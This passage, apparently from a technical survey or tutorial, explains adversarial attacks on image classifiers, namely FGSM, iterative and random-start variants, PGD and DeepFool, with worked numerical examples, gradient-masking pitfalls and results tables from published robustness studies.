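Here ℓ is any suitable loss, ℓ₀ is a value below which the model is always right, and ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linearization within the budget. In the example with a score of 4, the loss can rise by 0.675 before it reaches log 2, while the excess over the linearization is 1.205. The left side is negative, so the bound correctly guarantees nothing. Finlay and Oberman avoid the flat part of cross-entropy by using as the loss the highest rival output minus the correct class's output, whose sign shows whether the answer is right. If the outputs are the logits of a two-class linear model, ω is zero and the bound reduces to the critical budget.

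Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, compared the two linearizations on networks with ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. The logits of such a network are piecewise linear in the pixels. For a small enough perturbation the image usually stays within one piece, where linearizing the logits involves no error, but the loss is curved even there. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore linearize each gap, work out its lowest value within the budget, and only then compute the loss:

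$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-g_j(x) + \varepsilon \|\nabla g_j(x)\|_1}\Big).$$

In the logistic example, this gives the true value, 1.31. In their experiments on MNIST, with a network of three hidden layers and small budgets, it stayed much closer to the loss on attacked images than the linearized loss did.

With several classes, the formula tends to overestimate the worst loss because it assumes one perturbation can minimize every gap at once. Bertsimas and colleagues checked this on 46 tabular datasets, using PGD, a multi-step attack, to estimate the true worst loss. The formula's value was at least as high as the PGD estimate in 99% of cases for budgets from 0.0008 to 0.01, and in 86% at a budget of 0.3.

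### Several rivals pulling in different directions

With two classes, the signs of the loss gradient give the best perturbation against the only rival. With more classes they may not give the best perturbation against any of them. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla L(x) = -\sum_{j \ne y} p_j\,\nabla g_j(x),$$

where p_j is the probability of class j. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derive the gradient in this form. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives an equivalent formula, with the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients minus the gradient of the correct logit. The loss gradient is thus a mixture of the gap gradients, in which each rival counts in proportion to its probability. The weights add up to 1 − p_y, so the mixture also shrinks as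 the network grows more confident.

The loss gradient weights each rival class by its current probability, not by how easily the attacker can reach it. In the earlier cat example, fox was easier to reach, with a critical budget of 0.03 against 0.05 for dog. But dog has a probability of 0.175 and fox only 0.039, so the loss gradient gives the dog gap about four and a half times as much weight.

To see what this does, suppose that the classifier is linear and that only 200 pixels matter. At each of the first hundred, the dog gap has a slope of 0.3 and the fox gap a slope of −0.4. At each of the second hundred, the slopes are 0 and 0.6. These add up to the earlier gradient sums of 30 for dog and 100 for fox. At the first hundred pixels the dog term outweighs the fox term, so the loss gradient calls for darkening them, although this makes the fox gap wider. With a budget of 0.04, the possible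 perturbations have these effects:

| Signs taken from | First hundred pixels | Second hundred pixels | Cat–dog gap | Cat–fox gap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no perturbation | unchanged | unchanged | 1.5 | 3.0 | cat |
| loss gradient | darker | darker | 0.3 | 2.2 | cat |
| dog gap | darker | unchanged | 0.3 | 4.6 | cat |
| fox gap | brighter | darker | 2.7 | −1.0 | fox |

The perturbation from the loss gradient fails, and the one aimed at fox succeeds. For the successful perturbation, the linearized loss predicts a fall from 0.24 to about 0.19, but the loss actually rises to 1.33. As the fox gap closes, fox's probability and its weight in the mixture rise quickly, and the loss gradient at the original image does not reflect this.

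Even for a linear classifier, an image is not necessarily safe just because a single step along the signs of the loss gradient leaves the predicted class unchanged. An attacker can avoid this problem by trying each rival class separately, which requires extra backward passes.

### When the computed confidence rounds to 1

In exact arithmetic, a very confident network has a tiny loss gradient, but its signs are correct. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so at high confidence the signs can become wrong or disappear.

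Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) explain how this happens in standard software in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. They define the margin as the correct logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits, which is the gap when there is one rival. The software computes the correct class's probability as 1/(1 + e^{−m}), where m is now this margin. Adding a small enough number to 1 gives exactly 1, so beyond a certain margin the computed probability is 1 and the loss is 0. The cutoff is about 16.6 in the usual 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, it is about 5.5, which corresponds to a confidence of only 99.6%.

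The gradient vanishes in stages. Past the cutoff, the software computes a slope of zero for the loss with respect to the correct logit, but small positive slopes for the rivals. The computed input gradient is then Σp_j∇z_j, taken over the rivals, instead of Σp_j(∇z_j − ∇z_y). An attacker who follows it tries to raise the rival logits and ignores the correct one. Suppose the correct class is cat, the only rival is dog, and brightening a pixel raises the cat logit at a rate of 0.5 and the dog logit at a rate of 0.2. Brightening widens the gap between them at a rate of 0.3, so the attacker should darken the pixel. But the computed gradient contains only the dog term, so the attacker brightens the pixel and widens the gap.

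At a margin of about 88 in 32-bit arithmetic, the exponentials for the rival classes also become too small to represent. Every entry of the computed gradient is then zero, and since the sign of zero is zero, the attack returns the original image. The network appears robust only because the image was not perturbed. This is a form of gradient masking, in which the gradient at the image is uninformative although the network may misclassify nearby images.

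Attackers have several ways around this. Barron and colleagues rewrite the calculation so that it never adds the small term to 1, which keeps the gradient accurate until the exponentials underflow. Yu and colleagues divide every logit by the difference between the two highest before computing the loss, treating this divisor as a constant, and multiply by a factor chosen to limit rounding error. This preserves the order of the classes but changes the rival classes' relative weights in the gradient. With a factor of 1, the gaps of 1.5 and 3.0 in the cat example become 1 and 2, and dog's weight falls from 4.5 times fox's to 2.7 times.

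The simplest remedy is to differentiate a logit gap, which involves no exponentials. Shafahi and colleagues attacked the same networks through the cross-entropy loss and through the logits, with these results:

| Network and budget | Accuracy when attacking the loss | Accuracy when attacking the logits |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.3 | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 13.33% | 10.64% |
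| MNIST, trained on attacked images, 0.3 | 95.25% | 95.41% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on attacked images, 8/255 | 56.22% | 55.57% |

The choice mattered most for the ordinarily trained MNIST network and hardly at all for the networks trained on attacked images. Saturation would produce this pattern, since Shafahi and colleagues also found that training on attacked images made the logit gaps on MNIST smaller. However, they did not test the cause, and the different weighting of rivals could also contribute. A logit gap is also not always the best target for an attack. Yu and colleagues report finding more errors with their rescaled cross-entropy than with two losses built from logit differences, and suggest that those losses lose useful information by leaving out some of the logits.

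### The ratio as a distance to the boundary

The logit gap divided by the norm of its gradient estimates the distance from an image to the decision boundary between two classes, where their logits are equal. DeepFool used the Euclidean version to choose its steps. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, take the formula from DeepFool and use its minimum over the rival classes to estimate the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network. For a max-norm budget, the gradient sum replaces the Euclidean norm of the gradient.

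*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) gives the ratio for any ℓp norm and uses it in training, penalizing the network whenever an image's estimated distance from the boundary falls below a chosen value. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021) credits this use of linearization to two groups working independently. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) applies the same estimate in a network's inner layers and uses it to predict how much worse the network will do on new data than on its training data. In that paper, the distance is negative for an example on the wrong side of the boundary.

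Some later methods correct for changes in the slopes away from the image. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) describes CLEVER, a score that estimates how steep the network can be in the region around the image, and an extension that includes curvature. The paper uses the same approach for its own score, which predicts how much computation an attack will need, and does not present it as a guaranteed safe distance. *Neural Expansion* (2026) considers one direction at a time. It subtracts an allowance for linearization error from the correct class's lead, then divides by how fast the logits change in that direction. The result is a lower bound on how far the image can move that way before its label changes.

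The estimate depends on whether it is computed from softmax probabilities or logits. In *FaiR-N*, Sharma, Gee and colleagues (2020) wanted to compare how much applicants from different groups would have to change to reverse a refusal, such as a rejected loan application. They started from the ratio computed on the two softmax probabilities. Their formula for this ratio in terms of the logits is equivalent to sinh(g)/‖∇g‖₂, where g is the absolute logit gap, while the ratio computed on the logits is g/‖∇g‖₂. The two agree near the boundary, but at a gap of 4 the softmax version is almost seven times as large. For a linear classifier, the logit version is the exact distance. To make training faster, Sharma and colleagues then dropped the gradient and used only the logit gap. The gap tracks distance only if the gradient norm is about the same for every applicant. Doubling all the logits would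 also double the gap without moving the boundary.

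## The fast gradient sign method step by step

Estimating the critical budget takes a separate gradient for each rival class. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one, the gradient of the training loss. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it by linearizing the loss around the image and solving for the perturbation that raises it most within a max-norm budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

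An attacker who has the network's weights, an image x and its label y goes through these steps:

1. Run the image through the network to get the logits (the forward pass).
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss for label y.
3. Backpropagate the loss to the pixels with the weights held fixed (the backward pass), which gives one slope per pixel.
4. Replace each slope by its sign: +1, −1 or 0.
5. Multiply the signs by ε.
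6. Add the result to the image.
7. Clip the image to the range from 0 to 1.

The 2014 formula has no clipping, but implementations normally include it. The code in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library (Inkawhich, 2018), perturbs the image and then clips it. It then runs the altered image through the network again to check whether the label has changed, because FGSM does not include this check.

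For example, the four-pixel classifier from earlier has weights (2, −1, 0.5, −3) and a score of 0.3, so the probability of the correct class is 0.574 and the loss is 0.554. The slope of the loss with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight multiplied by −0.426, the negative of the probability of the wrong class.

| Pixel | Original value | Slope of the loss | Sign | After a step of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
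| 1 | 0.60 | −0.85 | −1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.43 | +1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.21 | −1 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.28 | +1 | 0.35 |

The score falls to −0.025 and the loss rises to 0.706, so the classifier misclassifies the image. Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM was built for speed rather than to find the closest adversarial example.

### Which label goes into the loss

The attacker can compute the step from the image's true label or from the label the network predicts. The choice matters only for images the network already gets wrong, because otherwise the two labels are the same. For a misclassified image, a step computed from the true label pushes the image further from the correct answer, while a step computed from the predicted label pushes it away from a wrong answer and may correct the error. Inkawhich's code avoids the issue by not attacking these images and counting them as errors.

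The choice between true and predicted labels matters more when a network has trained on FGSM images. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports on such a network, trained on ImageNet with perturbations made from the true labels. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of images perturbed by 8 gray levels. The network must therefore have misclassified at least 12% of the images when they were clean but classified them correctly once they were perturbed. Kurakin and colleagues call this "label leaking". They attribute it to one-step perturbations being so regular that the network learns to recognize the label from them. A perturbation made from the predicted label would be based on the network's wrong guess for those images, so it could not leak the true label. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues,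 2018) describes a widely used attack library that uses the predicted label by default, and advises against supplying the true one.

### Stepping towards a chosen class

In the targeted form, the attacker picks a class t and steps down its loss instead of up the loss of the correct class:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, t)).$$

With two classes, this is the same perturbation as before. With more, it can be quite different. Writing the gradient in terms of the logit gaps gives

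$$-\nabla L(x,t) = -\nabla g_t(x) + \sum_{j \ne y} p_j\,\nabla g_j(x).$$

The probabilities in the sum total 1 − p_y, so the first term usually dominates when the network is confident. The targeted step is then close to −ε sign(∇g_t), the perturbation assumed in the gradient-sum criterion for rival t.

In the earlier example with cat, dog and fox, ordinary FGSM failed at a budget of 0.04 because the loss gradient gave most weight to dog. A targeted step towards fox gives the same perturbation as the signs of the fox gap, so the classifier outputs "fox".

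An attacker who doesn't know which class is easiest to reach can aim for the class that the network considers least likely, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) proposed in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They chose it because ImageNet has many similar classes, and mistaking one breed of sled dog for another is not an interesting error. The least likely class is often hard to reach, but a step towards it can still cause some other error. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues report that one such step of 8 gray levels reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained Inception v3 network from 78.4% to 27.2%, which is an error rate of 72.8%. They give error rates of about 63% to 69% for untargeted FGSM at budgets from 2 to 32 gray levels, so aiming at the least likely class caused at least as many errors.

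Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a step towards a chosen class, starting from random noise instead of a photograph. On CIFAR-10, one gradient step made the network assign the noise to the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average. The rate was 100% for frogs and trucks but 24.7% for airplanes.

### What ε means after preprocessing

A budget is meaningful only relative to the scale of the pixels. For most networks, preprocessing subtracts a mean from the pixel values and divides by a standard deviation, so the inputs no longer lie between 0 and 1. If preprocessing treats each pixel separately, it doesn't change the signs of the gradient, because the standard deviation is positive, but it does change the size of the perturbation step.

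Inkawhich's MNIST network takes input normalized with a standard deviation of 0.3081. Adding 0.25 to the normalized input would change the pixel by only 0.25 × 0.3081, or about 0.077, which is 20 gray levels instead of 64. The code therefore undoes the normalization, adds the perturbation, clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, and normalizes again. With color images, each channel often has its own standard deviation, so a uniform step in normalized units becomes three different steps in pixel units.

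TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM* perturbs inputs scaled from −1 to 1, so its ε of 0.01 is 0.5% of the range, or about 1.3 gray levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same ε would be 1% of the range. Kurakin and colleagues keep pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, so their maximum perturbation of 8 is equivalent to 8/255 in papers that use a scale from 0 to 1.

The gradient-sum criterion works on any of these scales, provided the budget and the gradient use the same scale. Multiplying a budget in pixel units by the gradient sum for Inkawhich's normalized inputs would underestimate the shift by a factor of more than three.

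### What the sign discards

Taking the sign discards the relative sizes of the slopes, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as the most influential one. Under a max-norm budget the attacker loses nothing by this, since holding one pixel back does not let another move further. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that the true loss after the sign step falls short of the best possible by an amount of order ε². For a smooth loss, the shortfall therefore becomes negligible as the budget shrinks, but it may not be negligible at a budget as large as 0.25.

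A Euclidean budget is shared among the pixels, so small slopes matter. Movement spent on an unimportant pixel is no longer available for an important one. The best step for the linearized loss therefore moves each pixel in proportion to its slope, as it does for a linear classifier. Here is how the two kinds of step compare on the four-pixel classifier, where the attacker needs to lower the score by more than 0.3:

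| Step | Sizes of the four changes | Largest change | Euclidean length | Drop in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.050, 0.050, 0.050, 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.325 |
| Proportional, same Euclidean length | 0.053, 0.026, 0.013, 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.377 |
| Proportional, same largest change | 0.033, 0.017, 0.008, 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.238 |

At equal Euclidean length, the proportional step is more effective than the sign step. But it changes pixel 4 by 0.079, which exceeds the max-norm limit of 0.05. When scaled down to fit that limit, it is too small to change the label.

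Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, measure the mismatch by the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector. For a gradient with n nonzero entries,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|\nabla L\|_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\|\nabla L\|_2}.$$

The cosine between the gradient and its sign is also the fraction of the best linearized rise that a sign step achieves under a Euclidean budget. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, the cosine is about 0.8, so the sign step loses only a fifth of that rise. A step proportional to the gradient loses much more under a max-norm budget. For an image with 150,528 entries and the same distribution of slopes, it achieves only a little over a quarter of what the sign step does, because the whole step must shrink until the change to the steepest entry fits the budget. This would help to explain why signed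 gradients clearly outperform raw gradients in one-step attacks, a result that *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) quotes from earlier experiments.

Some libraries offer FGSM for other norms, often calling it the fast gradient method. Nicolae and colleagues divide the gradient by its Euclidean norm for a Euclidean budget, which gives the optimal step for the linearized loss. They divide by the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ1 budget, which stays within the budget but is not optimal, because the best ℓ1 step changes only the pixel with the largest absolute gradient.

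The sizes of the slopes still determine which signs matter most. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) ran FGSM with only some of the signs correct on 1,000 random images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Correct signs for the 30% of pixels with the largest slopes were enough to make the networks misclassify about 70% of the images. If the slopes were normally distributed, those pixels would contribute about 58% of the sum of the slopes' absolute values.

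This also makes sign steps practical for an attacker who can't compute gradients. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's method starts with a random pattern of signs, flips them in blocks, and keeps each flip unless the loss falls. If the loss is close to linear, the number of queries needed to match FGSM grows in proportion to the number of pixels. In practice, the method often needed far fewer queries, averaging 12 against a standard MNIST network.

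### The attacks of 2014

In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM with ε = 0.007 to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, labeled the altered picture a gibbon with high confidence, though a person sees no difference from the original. Goodfellow and colleagues describe 0.007 as the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, one gray level would be about 0.004, so the converted pixels must have covered a range of roughly 1.8.

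The panda is a single image, so it does not show how often the attack works. To measure that, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked several models on whole test sets. These included softmax regression, which is a linear classifier for several classes, and a maxout network, which is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, making it piecewise linear. They also included an RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs near stored reference points, and the MP-DBM, a generative model that also learns what the inputs look like.

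| Model | Data | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MP-DBM | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Without an attack, this kind of maxout network misclassified fewer than 1% of MNIST digits. Under attack, the RBF network also made many mistakes, but with almost no confidence in them.

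Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether averaging many networks would cancel out their individual weaknesses. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST from different random starting points and combined them. With ε = 0.25, the ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the perturbations were computed from the whole ensemble. It was still 87.9% when they were computed from only one member, an early sign that such perturbations transfer between models.

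These results are for 2014 networks that had no defense against the attack, and the MNIST budget was large. A change of 0.25 is 64 gray levels, which is plainly visible and eight times the usual budget for color photographs. In Inkawhich's examples, the perturbations start to show at about 0.15, although people can still read the digits at 0.3. So the MNIST results show that networks fail on images that people find easy, but they don't show that invisible changes cause failures.

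At smaller budgets the attack on MNIST is much weaker. Inkawhich's small convolutional network got these results:

| ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.1% | 96.1% | 87.4% | 71.1% | 48.6% | 27.2% | 14.1% |

The ε of 0.1 used on CIFAR-10 is hard to compare with modern values because Goodfellow and colleagues had preprocessed the images so that their values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. This ε was a fifth of a standard deviation, but it does not convert directly into gray levels.

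Much smaller perturbations can cause misclassification of ImageNet photographs. In "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World," Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Their smallest perturbation budget, 2 gray levels, halved the accuracy of an Inception v3 network.

### What FGSM leaves unchecked

FGSM never adds up the absolute slopes or compares the total with a logit gap, as the gradient-sum criterion requires, so it does not predict whether the attack will succeed. With two classes, the attacker could make that prediction with little extra computation, because dividing the gradient sum of the loss by 1 − p_y gives the gradient sum of the gap. In the four-pixel example, this is 2.77/0.426, or 6.5.

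FGSM also uses the whole budget even when a smaller perturbation would change the label. Given a budget of 0.25, it would move all four pixels in the example by 0.25, although anything above 0.046 is enough. Nicolae and colleagues' library has a separate option that tries increasing values of ε until the label changes. A larger step does not always lower accuracy further. In the physical-world experiments, accuracy stayed roughly the same for perturbations of 2 to 32 gray levels, then declined towards zero at 128, where the perturbation made the pictures unrecognizable even to people.

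When FGSM changes a correct label, it has found an adversarial example, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. When it fails, the image may still be vulnerable, because the gradient may change within the perturbation budget, the loss gradient may point toward a class that is not the easiest to reach, or rounding may have reduced the gradient to zero. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes how gradient masking can make defenses appear strong. Accuracy under FGSM is therefore only an upper limit on accuracy against the worst perturbation within the budget. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) still recommends FGSM as a baseline because it takes little computation and is easy to understand, and recommends PGD, which repeats the step, as the stronger test.

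A network's accuracy can be much lower under iterative attacks than under one-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on one-step attacks aimed at the least likely class. At a budget of 8 gray levels, it classified 74.5% of images correctly under the one-step attack, close to its accuracy on clean images. When they repeated small steps towards the same class within the same budget, its accuracy fell to 3.0%.

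## Repeated, random-start and smallest-step versions

FGSM measures the slopes once, at the original image, and then moves every pixel by the full budget. In a deep network, the slopes change as the pixels change. Later attacks keep the sign step but change how often the attacker measures the slopes, where the attack starts, or how far it moves.

### Small steps with fresh gradients

The basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in their physical-world experiments, replaces the single step of size ε with many steps of a smaller size α. The attacker recomputes the loss gradient before each one:

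$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

The clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the permitted range. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one gray level per step. With ε in gray levels, they took ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller, so ten steps for ε = 8 and twenty for ε = 16. They chose this number by rule of thumb, to let pixels change by the full ε without making the experiments too slow. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, instead divide ε equally among the steps, so the total change can never exceed it.

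A classifier with two classes and two mid-gray pixels shows why fresh gradients help. Let u and v be the changes to the pixels, and suppose the logit gap is

$$g = 0.05 + u + |v - 0.03|.$$

Darkening pixel 1 always lowers the gap. Brightening pixel 2 lowers it only until the change reaches 0.03, and brightening it further raises the gap again. With a budget of 0.08, FGSM and four steps of 0.02 give these results:

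| Attack | Change to pixel 1 | Change to pixel 2 | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| FGSM | −0.08 | +0.08 | 0.02 |
| small steps, after 1 | −0.02 | +0.02 | 0.04 |
| after 2 | −0.04 | +0.04 | 0.02 |
| after 3 | −0.06 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| after 4 | −0.08 | +0.04 | −0.02 |

After the second step, the slope at pixel 2 has changed sign, so the attacker reverses direction on pixel 2 and continues in the same direction on pixel 1, which FGSM can't do. The slopes at the original image are 1 and −1, so the gradient sum is 2 and the gradient-sum criterion predicts a critical budget of 0.04. But FGSM fails at 0.04 and at every larger budget, because past 0.03 the effects of changing the two pixels cancel and the gap stays at 0.02. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is 0.05.

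On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that the basic iterative method caused more errors than FGSM at budgets below 48 gray levels, and that larger budgets did not make it more effective. Repeating the step towards the least likely class made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets. The repeated steps produced finer perturbations that left the content of the picture intact even at larger budgets.

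The extra strength of repeated steps is specific to the network under attack. Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception v3 and then tested them on Inception v4. Repeated steps fooled Inception v3 every time, compared with 72.3% for FGSM, but they fooled Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for FGSM. They attribute this to overfitting, since greedy small steps settle into a maximum of the loss that is specific to one network. Adding momentum, so that each step follows the sign of a running total of past gradients, raised the success rate on Inception v4 to 48.8%. When the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited, they drop the sign and move a fixed length along the running total.

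### Starting from a random point

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat the repeated sign step as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimizing under constraints. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, the attacker projects the result back to the nearest point inside it. For a max-norm budget, this projection is the same pixel-by-pixel clipping as before. They add a random starting point, drawn from within the budget, to the basic iterative method. An attacker can run PGD from several random points and needs only one of the runs to succeed.

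The steps usually add up to more than the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 gray levels and a budget of 8, so a pixel that starts at one edge of the budget can move most of the way to the other. This is why PGD needs clipping, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out.

Mądry and colleagues compared attacks on two networks that they had trained on PGD perturbations:

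| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST, budget 0.3 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 100 steps from 20 random starts | 89.3% | not given |

Testing the CIFAR-10 network with FGSM alone would overstate its accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Mądry and colleagues warn against such tests and cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.7. Accuracy under the worst perturbation must be lower, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform gray.

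"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" also tested whether PGD misses much stronger perturbations. The test ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, until the loss stopped rising. The end points were far apart, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The paper conjectures that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss will not find significantly better maxima than PGD does.

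Even in a linear classifier, a tight cluster of losses doesn't show that the attack has found the highest one. In the earlier cat example, FGSM failed at a budget of 0.04 because it pushed the image towards dog instead of fox. Repeating the step doesn't help, because dog's weight in the gradient grows as the cat–dog gap closes, and the attacker ends at the same image as FGSM, with a loss of 0.62. A random start almost never helps either, because random changes to the 200 relevant pixels mostly cancel and leave dog well ahead of fox. Almost every run would therefore end at 0.62, although the perturbation aimed at fox reaches a higher loss and causes misclassification.

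### A random step before the single step

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, use randomness in an attack that still needs only one gradient. The attacker first moves every pixel up or down by α at random, computes the gradient at this new image x′, and spends the rest of the budget on a sign step:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x', y)).$$

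On a linear classifier, the random step shifts the score by zero on average, so with α = ε/2 the attack typically achieves only about half the shift of FGSM. The random step makes sense only if the gradient at the original image is misleading. Tramèr and colleagues suspected this of networks trained on one-step attacks, after plotting the loss of one such network around several images and finding sharp curvature close to each image. The gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further out.

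They tested the idea on 10,000 ImageNet images with a budget of about 16 gray levels, half of it random. All the attacks stepped towards the least likely class. The table gives the resulting error rates:

| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v4, ordinary training | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
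| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception v3, trained on one-step attacks | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained on one-step attacks | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The largest change is for the Inception v3 network trained on one-step attacks, whose error rate more than doubles. A random first step raises the error rate more than a first step along the gradient does. This network's gradient at the original images had an average norm of 0.17, against 0.10 for the ordinary Inception v3, so it had not vanished the way a gradient does when the computed confidence rounds to 1. A large gradient therefore does not guarantee that a sign step will work.

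The ordinary networks are also more vulnerable after a random step, although the sign step that follows is only half as long. Tramèr and colleagues take this to suggest that the loss is generally less smooth near the images themselves. However, perturbations that start with a random step transfer less well to other networks.

### DeepFool: computing the size of the step

The attacks so far perturb the input within a fixed ε. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They developed it mainly for Euclidean distance but also gave a version for the max norm. That version finds the size of its first step by solving the gradient-sum criterion for ε.

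The attacker begins with the class y that the network assigns to the original image and repeats the following steps from the current image x_i:

1. For every other class j, compute the logit gap g_j(x_i) and its input gradient.
2. Divide each gap by its gradient sum, and choose the rival with the smallest ratio.
3. Move every pixel by that ratio, in the direction that shrinks the chosen gap:

$$r_i = -\frac{g_j(x_i)}{\|\nabla g_j(x_i)\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla g_j(x_i)).$$

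4. Stop if the predicted label has changed. Otherwise, go back to step 1 with x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i.

At the original image, the ratio in step 3 is the estimated critical budget. DeepFool's first step therefore has the form of a sign step, but its size comes from the gap and its gradient sum, and its direction from the gradient of one gap instead of the loss. In the cat example, the ratios are 0.05 for dog and 0.03 for fox, so the attacker picks fox at once and moves each relevant pixel by 0.03, which makes the cat and fox logits equal.

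The steps often end on the boundary like this, without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the sum of the steps by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. For the cat image, this raises the change from 0.03 to 0.0306, and the classifier outputs "fox".

If the network is not linear, the image may keep its original label after the first step, in which case the attacker linearizes again at the new image. In the two-pixel example, the gap of 0.08 and gradient sum of 2 give a first step of 0.04, which leaves a gap of 0.02. The slope for pixel 2 has changed sign at the new image, so the second step, of size 0.02/2 = 0.01, darkens both pixels. The total change of −0.05 for pixel 1 and +0.03 for pixel 2 puts the image exactly on the boundary, and the extra 2% takes it across. DeepFool finds the smallest successful change in two steps on this image, where FGSM fails at any budget.

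With two classes, the Euclidean version of DeepFool is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Each round replaces the function with its tangent and moves to where the tangent reaches zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough. They also point out that the procedure is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. But if the final image has a different label and its pixels are still in range, the size of DeepFool's change is an upper limit on the true critical budget.

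Each round computes the gradient of every logit under consideration, so the method is slower than FGSM. For GoogLeNet, the Euclidean version took 800 milliseconds per image, compared with 80 for FGSM.

### How much smaller the perturbations were

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the max-norm version with FGSM on four networks. They divided the largest change to any pixel by the largest value in the image, and averaged this relative perturbation over the test set:

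| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 |

If the brightest value in a CIFAR-10 image is 1, the figures for the Network in Network model correspond to about 2 gray levels for DeepFool and 6 for FGSM.

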